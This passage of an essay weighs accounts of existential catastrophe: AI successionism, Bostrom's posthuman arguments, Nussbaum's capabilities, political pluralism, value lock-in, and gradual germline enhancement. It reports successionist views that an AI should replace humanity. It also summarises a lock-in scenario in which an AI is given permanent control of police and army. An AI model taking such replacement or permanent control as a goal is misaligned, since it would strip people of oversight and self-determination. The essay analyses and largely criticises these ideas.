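Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium, held in New York in September 2025, on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued there that AI should be a tool for human flourishing. According to Vox, the organiser, AI market researcher Dan Faggella, told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), the writer David Shapiro, who used to believe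 in succession but now rejects it, summarises Faggella's view as a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026) reproduces the post along with reactions from Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, and Dean Ball of OpenAI, who both took Musk to be describing the replacement of humanity. That is a natural inference, but Musk doesn't say in the post what should happen to humans. He also doesn't say whether the superintelligence has to be conscious. If it doesn't, the outcome he calls a success could be a disaster by Bostrom's account.

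The economist Robin Hanson appeals to evolution to support a more accepting attitude to AI. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, quotes Hanson's claim that human-level AIs would be "literally our descendants", and that natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, however different they are. Bostrom's 2004 paper contains a good reply to the point about natural selection. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody should conclude that the outcome was good.

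Ćirković defends transhumanism and denies that most transhumanists see human extinction as necessary, unavoidable or desirable. He observes that old forms of life often survive when new ones appear. Bacteria survived the arrival of more complex cells, and birds continued to diversify as mammals spread. These cases show that coexistence is possible but not that it is likely, since every other species of Homo has died out. Much would depend on whether humans and posthumans wanted the same resources.

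Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes people who want newly built AIs to displace humans from people who want humans to transform themselves, and criticises both. One of Torres's examples is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that uploading carries risks but "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". Torres doubts that Amodei would ever publicly call for the human species to die out, but thinks it would die out anyway, because posthumans would find ordinary humans useless and expensive to keep. This is a prediction about posthumans, not evidence of what Amodei wants. Shiller's premise about resources makes the prediction more worrying, because it would give even benevolent posthumans a reason to want fewer humans.

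A person can oppose succession and still think that AI must eventually surpass humans. In an open letter that Torres quotes, the blogger Scott Alexander applies the foreclosure claim to machines, objecting that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Alexander wants scientists to have enough time to make such AI safe first. This differs from letting it replace people, although Torres classifies both proposals as pro-extinctionist.

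Others accept the loss of human control without welcoming it. Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that many people in San Francisco regard yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he did not prefer this outcome but saw no alternative and feared that everyone might die instead. Teslo objects that even these optimistic visions leave people little room to determine their own future.

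*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay from October 2025, suggests that successionist ideas spread because AI risk is painful to think about, and believing that replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves the distress. This may explain why some people hold the view, but a comforting belief can still be true, so opponents also need to answer the arguments for it.

One argument in *Alignment and succession* is aimed at people who say that there is no objective value and that everyone should just pursue their own desires. It points out that this could lead to succession anyway, because researchers would fulfil their desire to build powerful AI, and the AI would then fulfil its desire to take over the universe. But people who think values are only preferences can still prefer that humanity continue, and act on that preference while they have the power to do so.

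### Better for posthumans, or better for us

Agar's species-relativism implies that present humans might have no reason to want to become posthuman, even if posthumans would have magnificent lives. Bostrom replies with the philosopher David Lewis's theory of value, which holds that something is valuable for a person exactly when that person would desire to desire it if they knew it fully and thought about it with complete clarity. Some posthuman goods may meet this condition even though nobody can yet imagine them. They would then already be human values, and pursuing them would help people realise their own ideals.

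The difficulty is becoming perfectly acquainted with them. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, opens with George Berkeley's remark that anyone who knew what it was to be an angel for an hour would hate to return to this world, even to sit on its brightest throne. But if people can appreciate an angel's life only by becoming something like an angel, the preference may be the angel's and not that of the human who had to choose. The citizens of Huxley's *Brave New World* might not want to return to ordinary life either. Lewis could exclude them because they don't think clearly, but someone would still have to judge which changes improve people's thinking and which only make them content.

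Bostrom admits that a human might change so much that they were no longer the same person. He thinks this is less of a danger when a change adds capacities and preserves memories, activities and feelings. Education, for example, can transform someone's intellectual life without making them a different person. He also says that people could prefer future generations to be posthuman even if nobody now alive could become posthuman. That may be right, but it no longer shows that the change would be good for us. Like Shiller's argument, it relies on there being a reason to create better-off people.

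### Unknown gains and astronomical numbers

It is also hard to say how large the gains would be. In a passage quoted in The American Scholar, Bostrom imagines a posthuman on their 170th birthday listening to "music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak". This tells us the music would be much better, but not what it would be like. Bostrom recommends exploring the posthuman range carefully and in small steps, which is a sensible response to ignorance and a good reason not to ban the exploration forever. But a transhumanist who calls such a ban an existential catastrophe has to claim that the expected gains are very large.

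Greaves's test gives an idea of how large. Suppose the number of people is the same either way, and a posthuman life is worth k times as much as a human one. Without a ban, the chance of a posthuman future is p, and otherwise people stay as they are. Leaving aside the risk of extinction, and counting the human future as 1, the future has an expected value of 1 + p(k − 1) without the ban and 1 with it. If the threshold α is one half, the ban is an existential catastrophe only if p(k − 1) is greater than 1. Posthuman lives must then be more than three times as good as human lives if p is 50%, and more than eleven times as good if p is 10%. A transhumanist may believe this, but there is little evidence because nobody has observed a posthuman life.

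The required ratio falls if posthumans would far outnumber humans. Bostrom estimates that at least 10^16 biological humans could live on Earth while it remains habitable, assuming a population of a billion for a billion years. If biological humans settled the accessible universe, they could live at least 10^34 years in total. Minds running on computers could live at least 10^54 years.

The first figure is large enough to support Bostrom's argument that preventing extinction should have very high priority. It doesn't support the foreclosure claim, because people who stayed on Earth in their present form could live all 10^16 of those lives. The second figure gives that claim little support, since it is also for biological humans. Only the third makes foreclosure look catastrophic on numbers alone. If it is correct, a future without digital minds would contain at most about one part in 10^20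 of the life that was possible. Even a 1% chance that it is correct would outweigh everything else in the calculation.

But if the number of future lives is enough to make the future enormously valuable, the third premise is unnecessary. The lives could be those of digital minds that are no happier than present people and are not anyone's descendants. This reasoning could also justify taking terrible risks with the people who exist now. Hendrycks (2026) warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Shiller rules out force, but someone who only added up lives would have to accept it if it made 10^54 years of life even slightly more likely.

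Bostrom presents his figures for future lives as following from a simplified theory, and calls his principle of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe a rule of thumb at best, because there are other moral ends. He also gives reasons to prevent catastrophe that don't depend on the figures, such as Adams's shared project and a duty to pass on what earlier generations achieved. These are good reasons to prevent extinction but weaker reasons to fear foreclosure, since ordinary humans could continue the project and pass on the inheritance for a very long time. Without the largest figures, the foreclosure claim depends on how much better posthuman lives would be, which nobody yet knows.

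## Pluralist accounts: catastrophe as the loss of many ways of being human

If nobody knows how much better posthuman lives would be, it seems rash to commit the whole future to them, or to keeping people exactly as they are. Pluralists agree, and many would even without the uncertainty. They think there is more than one good way of being human, and some think a future with room for only one would be a disaster, whichever it was.

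Three separate claims go by the name of pluralism:

- Conceptual pluralism: there are several legitimate concepts of human nature, and no fact makes one of them the real one.
- Value pluralism: the human good has several parts, and more of one cannot make up for a lack of another.
- Political pluralism: people and cultures must be free to give their own answers to the question of what a human life should be.

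A person can hold any of these views without the others. A biologist might agree that "human nature" refers to several different things and still think pleasure is the only good. A devout believer might hold that God gave humans one nature, but that nobody has the right to force others to live by it. A despot might accept a list of ten irreducible goods and impose it on everyone.

### An argument without an end

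Kronfeldner, the main defender of conceptual pluralism, calls being human an "essentially contested concept", meaning that disagreement about it is part of the concept and will probably never end. For example, people interested in what stays the same over evolutionary time dismiss writing as mere culture, while those interested in how humans change, perhaps fast enough to save the planet, may think writing matters a great deal.

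In the synopsis of her 2018 book, Kronfeldner describes a looping effect, in which explaining behaviour by human nature influences how people later behave. She also warns that what people mean by human nature in everyday speech varies with the speaker, but the idea is still used to treat some people as less than human. Defining existential catastrophe by a list of human traits risks treating people who lack one of those traits in the same way.

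Kronfeldner deliberately separates the scientific concepts of human nature from the moral one, so none of this establishes which futures are bad. The closest thing to a test is her view that people never stop arguing about what makes them human, and that this argument is itself a human trait. A future in which nobody could ever reopen the question would then have lost something human, even if everyone in it belonged to Homo sapiens. Calling this an existential catastrophe would require the further claim that the argument accounts for most of the value the future could hold. Kronfeldner doesn't claim that, and many people would be happy to live in a world that had lost interest in the question.

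### Ten capabilities and no exchange rate

Martha Nussbaum's value pluralism has more definite implications. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she lists ten central capabilities: a life of normal length, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of the senses and imagination, emotional attachment, practical reason, affiliation with others, a relationship with other species, play, and control over one's political and material surroundings. A capability is a real opportunity, which people may decline to use. Someone who fasts has the capability to be well nourished, but someone who is starving does not.

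Nussbaum holds that justice requires a minimum level of each capability for every person, and that a surplus of one does not excuse a shortfall in another. A government that made its citizens rich but never let them vote would still be failing them. By the corresponding test, an existential catastrophe occurs if humanity as a whole falls permanently below the threshold for any central capability. The test must apply to humanity as a whole because many millions of people are already below some threshold, and their situation, however unjust, is not yet humanity's permanent condition.

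By this test, *Brave New World* is a catastrophe, since its citizens have health and endless amusement but hardly any practical reason or deep attachment. Bostrom's future of conscious workers who never play is also a catastrophe, however rich they become. A permanent loss of political control to AI would count too, even if the AI were kind. But the thresholds are minimums, so posthumans who lived for a thousand years and navigated by sonar would pass as long as they kept the other capabilities. Goldin's objection to a hive mind also fits the list, and would apply equally to a hive of unmodified humans.

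The test differs from Greaves's in its arithmetic. Suppose someone scores each of the ten capabilities from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 5, and a future scores 10 on all of them except play, where it scores 0. The total is 90 out of 100, a loss of one tenth, which is too small to count as an existential catastrophe on Greaves's test if α is one half. Nussbaum's approach applies the threshold to each score separately, so this future fails because of its score for play.

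This makes the test very sensitive. If humanity moved permanently to space habitats with no animals or plants, it would lose its relationship with other species. That would be sad, but few people would compare it to extinction. Nussbaum holds that nothing else makes up for such a loss, but this doesn't mean that nothing else is worth having afterwards. One could restrict the test to practical reason and affiliation, which she singles out because they organise all the other capabilities. Losing either for good is much closer to what people usually mean by an existential catastrophe, but the restricted test would no longer count the world without play as one.

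### Who may impose a way of life

Political pluralists object less to what a future contains than to how it came about and whether anyone can leave it. Schuster and Woods's *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* (2021), a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, argues for sharing the planet on the principle that "no one single idea or way of existence" may own it. It follows that permanently imposing one form of life, human or posthuman, would count as an existential catastrophe. This would include both a permanent ban on transforming human beings and a law forcing everyone to be transformed.

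It does not condemn free agreement. If everyone chose to become posthuman and their descendants could change back, nobody would have imposed anything. The strong pluralist in the earlier numerical example would still mourn the change, because that person wanted humans and posthumans to exist side by side. Variety can also exist without freedom, as it would under a tyrant who assigned a different form of life to each continent and shot anyone who tried to leave.

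The table applies the two tests to five futures, all of which last.

| Future | Does a central capability fall below its threshold? | Does someone impose one form of life? |
|---|---|---|
| A world authority bans all transformation of humans | No, if people otherwise live well | Yes |
| A world authority makes everyone a capable posthuman | No, once the change is over | Yes |
| Everyone freely becomes posthuman and could change back | No | No |
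| *Brave New World* | Yes | Yes |
| Many closed communities, some of which never teach girls to read | Yes, for those girls | Not on the world as a whole |

In the last case, the freedom of cultures conflicts with the freedom of the people in them. Nussbaum would side with the girls. A political pluralist can do the same by insisting that individuals be free to choose for themselves and to leave, but this already limits which cultures can survive unchanged.

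Schuster and Woods develop their position partly in reply to the philosopher Ray Brassier, who asks what is reasonable about accepting birth, suffering and death as unalterable facts. They grant that the present human condition isn't sacred, but they object that technology for remaking it might escape all control, leaving people unable to revise what they had done. They draw on Hans Jonas, and read him as opposing permanent decisions on behalf of future generations without demanding that humans stay the same. On this reading, he is closer to the pluralists than to the bioconservatives.

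Schuster and Woods's account is less neutral than the principle about sharing the planet suggests. They think that care for others grows out of being mortal and vulnerable, and they accuse transhumanists of wanting to abolish that condition. But if no way of existence may own the earth, then a mortal way of life may not own it either, and a community that gave up ageing would have as good a claim to its share as one that didn't. Schuster and Woods partly accept this when they say that people might welcome some ways of living with superintelligence.

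### Genocide and the worlds that have already ended

Genocide can destroy a language, a religion and a way of being human, along with the people who lived it. Bostrom's 2002 paper classifies genocide as terminal but local, so it does not count as an existential risk. He also wrote that even the worst disasters of the past, including the world wars, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" for humankind as a whole.

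In *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot, the two scholars object to Bostrom's choice of "Earth-originating intelligent life" as the thing that has to survive. Under his definition, people can suffer terrible violence without any existential catastrophe, provided that intelligence recovers. Kerry Mackereth, one of the hosts, gives the example of famines under the British Empire, which threatened the existence of the groups that suffered them. In their book, Schuster and Woods also cite the theorist Claire Colebrook, who argues that Bostrom wants to preserve an ability rather than a people, so that the loss of intelligence counts as extinction and the loss of a people "merely" as genocide.

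Defenders of the category of existential catastrophe can reply that it marks how many people an event affects and whether they can recover, and does not rank suffering. The field uses a separate term, global catastrophic risk, for disasters that could do enormous harm without ending humanity or its prospects. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of extinction risks, draws the same distinction.

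This answers the charge that the definition itself belittles the victims. It is less successful when applied to Bostrom's further claim that preventing existential catastrophes should have very high priority, because that claim ranks what to prevent, even though it doesn't rank suffering. It also leaves open why permanence should be measured only by the future of humankind. For a murdered people the loss is already permanent, and if the value of humanity lies partly in its many ways of life, some of humanity's potential has been lost with them.

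With α set at one half, Greaves's test counts a loss as an existential catastrophe only if it removes more than half of the future's remaining value. Suppose there are 100 equally valuable ways of life, extinction is worth 0, and a way of life is never replaced once it is gone. They disappear one at a time, each unexpectedly. The first loss removes 1% of the future's value, and even when only two are left, losing one removes exactly half. Ninety-nine of the hundred could therefore disappear without any single loss counting as an existential catastrophe. Greaves can avoid this by treating the whole series as one event, which would meet the test. But a genocide within the series would then be part of an existential catastrophe, though people might not know it at the time.

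In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, the international relations scholars Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) ask whose world people mean when they say the world is ending. They argue that popular and academic writing about human extinction aims to secure white futures rather than futures in general. Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* raises a related objection, that definitions based on lost value tie the field to one group's values. In *The End of the World, for Whom?*, a writer from the climate justice movement points out that today's global civilisation was built on the destruction of others, whose descendants already live after an apocalypse.

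Mitchell and Chaudhury's treatment of Robin Hanson shows a weakness and a strength of their argument. In 2008 Hanson suggested stocking underground refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, whose skills would help humanity survive if civilisation collapsed. Mitchell and Chaudhury read this as a proposal to imprison and enslave people of colour for the sake of a white future. Hanson replied in *Bizarre Accusations* that he meant to hire them with their consent, and asked how repopulating the world with people of colour would promote whiteness. He is right that the passage doesn't propose slavery, but it does treat foraging as the first stage on the way back to farming and industry. If the survivors liked foraging and never left it, Bostrom would classify the result as permanent stagnation, while a political pluralist would want to know whether they had chosen it.

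Mitchell and Chaudhury look for better futures in the work of Black, Indigenous and other writers of colour. Chipato and Chandler are wary of these visions too, because they think attempts to imagine a world beyond modernity tend to bring back modern ways of governing, disciplining and assimilating people.

### Keeping the options open

If no one has the right to settle the future for everyone else, an obvious precaution is to delay irreversible decisions. Toby Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have both proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from disaster and debates what a good life and a good society would be before committing itself. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one kind of viatopia, an intermediate state from which society is on track for a future close to the best possible, whatever that turns out to be.

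MacAskill compares viatopia to a good education for a teenager who has no idea what to do in life. John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have equivalents, including scientific knowledge, material abundance and the ability to avoid war. A viatopia would also keep a wide range of futures possible and help people reflect on their values.

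The danger is lock-in. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, uses a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the future is locked in once uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run has fallen greatly, even if the feature has not appeared yet. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

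One route is for a dominant power to train an advanced AI to uphold a constitution, give the AI control of the police and army, and store copies of it in several places. If later versions began to drift from their purpose, the original could check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

Rulers who could design the next generation could also make it like the regime, so that nobody would rebel and no police would be needed. This would end the argument Kronfeldner describes about what it means to be human more thoroughly than censorship could. MacAskill adds that the same could happen without a dictator, if ordinary parents and engineers passed on the moral views of their time too perfectly.

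Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes several ways to keep options open, such as delaying space settlement and slowing very rapid progress in AI. MacAskill also recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its founders began with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

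A viatopia must be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its arrangements. This is a mild form of lock-in, which is in tension with the aim of keeping the future open, though a pluralist might accept it to keep everything else open. The idea also assumes that some futures are close to the best possible and that better arguments can lead people towards them. MacAskill treats the debate as a stage on the way to such a future. Someone who agrees with Kronfeldner that being human is endlessly contestable would not expect the debate to finish, and might not want it to.

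### When one option closes another

Keeping every option open is impossible if using one removes another. Some people might want to fill the galaxy with digital minds, while others might want to leave the stars alone so that their descendants can decide. MacAskill thinks star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer, in which case whoever arrives first could keep them forever. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's energy output could send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Allowing anyone to go would then decide the matter for everyone, but forbidding it would take the option away from those who want to settle the stars.

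A long reflection doesn't avoid the problem, because anyone who hoped to become posthuman and died during it would lose that option permanently. But an irreversible settlement would take an option from every later generation, not just from people alive during a pause. Pluralists therefore have a reason to choose a restriction that later generations can lift rather than a permission they can't withdraw.

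People's ability to lift the restriction in practice depends on what happens each time it comes up for renewal. If a ban expires every 20 years and has a 90% chance of renewal each time, it will last 200 years on average, and its chance of lasting a thousand years is under 1%. But suppose those who benefit from the ban use each term to strengthen their position, so that the chance of its lapsing halves every time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The chance that it never lapses is then about 81%. MacAskill calls this kind of process "lock-in escape velocity". An expiry clause alone doesn't prevent it, so a pluralist also has to stop the people in charge of a temporary measure from making each renewal easier than the last.

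Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* raises a related worry that limiting competition between values requires a central power strong enough to stop change for a while, and that such a power would be well placed to stop it permanently. Hanson adds that even a power that ruled the Earth for ages would probably face competition from aliens in about a billion years, so its rule would not last forever, though this would not help the people living under it before then.

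Sometimes people could divide the territory instead. If star systems are easy to defend, a treaty could give some to the settlers and reserve others, and each side could hold its share without a world government to protect it. Easy defense would make a fair division last, just as it would make a land grab permanent. But the division would also be a permanent decision on behalf of future generations, which Schuster and Woods want to avoid. It also works only for options whose effects stay within the territory assigned to them. If the first group to build a superintelligence could dominate everyone else, as Bostrom fears, a border would not protect those who had declined to build one.

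### A rival account or a truce

Bioconservatives and transhumanists could both accept political pluralism as a rule for living together while still disagreeing about what is good. The rule has practical advantages for anyone who might be wrong or end up on the losing side. MacAskill's societal primary goods are naturally read as pluralist in this political sense, since they are supposed to be useful whatever future people want. Nussbaum also offers her capabilities as a basis for political agreement among people with different religions and philosophies, not as a complete account of the good life.

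But pluralism also leads to conclusions that neither side would reach alone. A bioconservative may see a permanent ban on transforming humans as a great success, and some transhumanists would be glad if everyone became posthuman, even under pressure. A political pluralist considers both outcomes catastrophes. Political pluralism therefore looks like a third account of what is valuable, in which people's freedom to shape their own form of life matters for its own sake.

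One test of which kind of pluralism someone holds is whether they would impose their own view if they were certain it was right and had the power to do so. If they would, they accept pluralism only as a truce. Rawls called this kind of arrangement a modus vivendi and warned that it is stable only while the balance of power holds.

The earlier numerical example shows how narrow that balance can be. The bioconservative valued a future with only humans at 100, one with only posthumans at 0, and coexistence at 40. The transhumanist's values were 10, 100 and 90. If the two sides can either coexist or fight over which future there will be, and fighting itself does no harm, the bioconservative prefers coexistence when the chance of winning is below 40%. The transhumanist prefers it when the bioconservative's chance is above about 11%. Both therefore prefer coexistence between those figures, and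 outside them one side does better by fighting. Counting the harm done by a fight would widen the range, but a technology that gave one side an overwhelming advantage could still end coexistence. The stronger side would then have a reason to continue it only if it valued the other side's freedom for its own sake.

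## Human enhancement and the slow change of the species

Humans could become posthumans over many generations, so the two might never face each other as rivals. Parents who wanted only slightly healthier or cleverer children could eventually produce a new species without anyone intending it.

### How enhancement could make a new species

Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, lists three things that members of a species generally share: ancestry, a similar genome and the ability to have children with one another. Enhancement doesn't break ancestry. But changes to the germline (eggs, sperm and early embryos) pass to later generations, and they can build up until people with the old and new genomes can no longer have children together.

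Suppose people in generation 10 replace one gene with a better version, and people in generation 30 make a change to another gene that works well only with the first. Everyone alive by then has both changes and is healthy. A child with one parent from generation 40 and one from today would inherit an untested mixture of old and new versions, and some mixtures might be fatal or leave the child sterile. Biologists think many natural species separated in roughly this way. Differences in chromosomes can also create a barrier to interbreeding, as they do between horses and donkeys, whose offspring are almost always sterile.

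The size of the differences between two populations doesn't determine whether they are separate species. Great Danes and chihuahuas look less alike than many separate species do, yet they belong to the same species. People with a rearranged chromosome are often healthy and discover it only when they have trouble having children. If a whole population had the same rearrangements, its members might be unable to have children with us but still think and feel exactly as we do, and hardly anyone would call that a catastrophe.

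### What is possible now

Embryo selection, the mildest technique, alters no genes. Some companies rank IVF embryos by polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani and colleagues calculated that choosing the top-scoring embryo would add only about 2.5 centimetres of height or 2.5 IQ points, compared with a couple's average embryo. Scores have improved since, so the gain may now be larger, but selection can only choose among variants the parents already carry.

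In *Heritable polygenic editing* (2025), Visscher and colleagues modelled the effect of editing several genetic variants at once. They found that a fairly small number of edits could in theory greatly reduce a person's risk of heart disease, Alzheimer's disease or schizophrenia, but warned that a variant that protects against one disease may increase the risk of another.

Laboratories are a long way from editing human embryos safely. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, sometimes cuts in the wrong place or edits only some of an embryo's cells. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it can't tell whether the rest are sound. Newer tools are more precise, and in one study of ordinary body cells they kept unintended insertions and deletions below one in 500 edits. Tangermann's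 *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (2026) reported in June that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. Experts still doubt that editing would raise intelligence much, since it depends on many genes and on the environment.

Some entrepreneurs are interested in enhancement. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, Max Berry of the biotech company Nucleostream showed a slide that read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". Berry reasoned that couples can nearly always avoid a serious genetic disease by screening their embryos. This has some support, since Undark cites an estimate that editing could help with fewer than a dozen US births a year where screening could not.

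Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is illegal in many countries. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) counted more than 50 that prohibit heritable modification, including 29 that had ratified the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on biomedicine. Japan passed a law against gene-edited "designer babies" in July 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). In the United States, the main barrier is a clause that prevents the drug regulator from considering any trial involving edited embryos. Congress has attached it to spending bills every year for about a decade, which makes it an example of the renewable restriction that pluralists favour. Congress may stop renewing it. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reported that the startup Origin Genomics hopes to prove that the benefits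 of editing out disease outweigh the risks.

### Fifty generations

Suppose parents in each generation choose one small improvement for their children, such as a better memory, resistance to a disease or a few more healthy years. Everyone takes part, so the population never splits, and no child differs in kind from its parents. After fifty generations, or about 1,250 to 1,500 years, people live for three centuries and could not have children with anyone alive today.

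Ensatina salamanders, which live in a ring around California's Central Valley, show a version of this across space instead of time. Neighbouring populations interbreed around most of the ring, but the populations at its two ends rarely do where they meet.

This is a problem for the view that humanity ends when Homo sapiens does. It seems obvious that children belong to their parents' species, and also that two populations which cannot interbreed are separate species. These principles conflict if generation 50 cannot interbreed with us, because an unbroken chain of parents and children still connects us. One could drop the rule about parents and compare every generation with people living now, but generation 10 would be an equally good standard. Even with a fixed standard, fertility would probably decline gradually. If one partner were from today, perhaps 90% of couples could have children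 when the other was from generation 20, 50% when the other was from generation 30, and 5% when the other was from generation 40. A species normally goes extinct on the date its last member dies, but here nobody could identify the last Homo sapiens.

Humanity could be lost even if no single generation lost it. Latin disappeared as a native language in this way. Every generation of parents could talk to their children, and there was no first speaker of Italian, but the language gradually changed from Latin into Italian.

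It doesn't show that anything valuable disappeared, either, since Italians have a perfectly good language. If each generation lost 2% of what made life worth living, almost two thirds of it would be gone after fifty generations, while a 2% gain per generation would make life about 2.7 times as good. Both changes would be equally gradual, so a bioconservative needs an argument about value as well as the observation that small steps add up.

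Bioconservatives who have such an argument would disagree widely about when the catastrophe occurred. Habermas would be alarmed in the first generation, when parents began designing their children, even though the children were biologically ordinary. Kass might wait until people no longer expected to die at anything like the usual age. For Agar, the loss would come when people could no longer appreciate what humans properly value, which might happen in generation 15, in generation 45 or never.

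Transhumanists see no catastrophe as long as the descendants are conscious and live well. They would count it as a catastrophe if someone had permanently stopped the process in generation 5. They can't say when people became posthuman, but the date matters less to them because they care about the quality of lives, which comes in degrees.

Someone who applies Nussbaum's list of capabilities would find nothing wrong with longer lives and better memories, but a political pluralist would ask how freely parents had chosen them for their children. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and technology at Arizona State University, told Undark that the people most likely to use gene editing would do so reluctantly. One of his examples is a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and has the option of changing a future child's skin colour. If children without the latest improvement couldn't compete,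 fifty generations of legally free choices could impose a single form of life on everyone.

Greaves's expected-value test can give another date for the catastrophe. Suppose a bioconservative values an unmodified future at 100 and the new species at 0, and ignores other risks. When the process begins, the chance that it will end in a new species is 10%. In generation 8 the last communities of unmodified people start modifying themselves too, and the chance rises to 95%. Expected value falls from 90 to 5, so the catastrophe happens in generation 8, while everyone is still Homo sapiens. The vague boundary between species matters much less on this test, because the date depends on when turning back became unlikely.

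Technology could delay that moment. *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (2026) reports that the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan think new molecular methods for reversing edits undermine the traditional case against heritable editing. People would have to want to reverse the edits, and doing so would help most in the early generations. By generation 50, later changes might depend on earlier ones, so removing a single edit could do more harm than good.

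### A duty to become something better

So far nobody in the example has aimed at a new species, but Rueda considers whether people ought to. Rueda starts from Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, which says that people who are going to have a child should have the one with the best prospects in life. Most people want humanity to keep having descendants, so Rueda extends the principle to humanity as a whole. If posthumans would have the best lives, humanity should create them. Rueda calls this the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, a duty to direct enhancement towards a posthuman existence "substantially more valuable than its predecessors".

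The principle can imply that humans should go extinct. An impartial utilitarian has no reason to favour their own species, and if each posthuman life contained twice as much well-being as a human one, a posthuman future could be better even with a smaller population. Rueda concludes that applying the principle consistently means accepting human extinction as a duty rather than an optional, heroic sacrifice.

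This conclusion follows only if resources are scarce, which Shiller also assumes in arguing for artificial replacement. If there is room for both humans and posthumans, it is enough to add posthumans without replacing anyone.

Rueda presents the principle in order to reject it, and makes three objections:

- The replacement problem: many people would refuse to take part, so the likely result is two populations living side by side, with new hierarchies and perhaps violence.
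- Intergenerational injustice: earlier generations, and the animals used in research, would bear the costs of a benefit that might never arrive. An asteroid or a nuclear war could end the project halfway.
- The alignment problem: posthumans may not value what people now want for them. Transhumanists themselves say that humans cannot imagine posthuman capacities. Posthumans might even find their own well-being inadequate and seek to replace themselves in turn.

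The objections about replacement and injustice concern harms, which a utilitarian can add up and may still think are outweighed by the benefits. They also have little force in the case of the fifty generations, since everyone takes part and each generation benefits. The alignment problem is harder to outweigh because it makes the benefit itself doubtful. Small steps reduce this problem, though, since parents probably share most of their children's values. Rueda admits that even moderate enhancement might eventually turn humans into another species, and leaves that problem unsolved.

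### A treaty to preserve the species

The lawyers Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) would prefer to stop the process before it starts. *Protecting the Endangered Human* drafts a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species that would oblige governments to outlaw starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with embryos or reproductive cells intentionally modified in a heritable way. They wanted both to become international crimes.

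In "Protecting the Endangered Human" (2002), George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi argue that human rights depend on membership of a single species, so no scientist or company may alter it alone. Only a body that represents everyone on the planet could make that decision. They propose a treaty banning human cloning and inheritable genetic alterations. The ban would shift the burden of proof, because anyone who wanted to use these techniques would first have to get the law changed. They accept that cloning might be justified if some disaster left everyone sterile.

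Their greatest fear is genocide. Posthumans might see ordinary humans as savages fit for slavery or slaughter, and ordinary humans might attack first to prevent this. Bostrom replies that there would probably be a continuum of people with different modifications, not two hostile species. He adds that the tallest 90% of the population could already gang up on the shortest tenth, but laws and institutions prevent this. The comparison is imperfect because tall people don't form separate families and communities, as members of another species would. In May 2025, according to Undark, the leaders of three gene and cell therapy organisations warned that enhancement for a privileged few could create a new branch of human evolution. The argument from genocide applies only if the population divides, so it doesn't apply to the fifty-generation case, where the two species never exist at the same time.

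The treaty also fits its purpose poorly. It would forbid parents to replace a rare disease gene with the version most people have, which would make the child's genome more typical of the species. But it would allow embryo selection, which could change the population a great deal over many generations. It would ban cloning, which only copies an existing genome, because Annas and colleagues expect people who can clone children to start improving them.

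Gregory Stock, who favours heritable modification, argued that no such treaty could be enforced, because every country would have an economic incentive to defect and capture the market. Countries also have trouble agreeing on a treaty in the first place. The Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003) describes how the United Nations voted 80 to 79 to suspend talks on a narrower treaty, against human cloning. Calls for international rules continue, and *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson want scientific and ethical standards backed by credible international oversight.

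### Enhancement as protection

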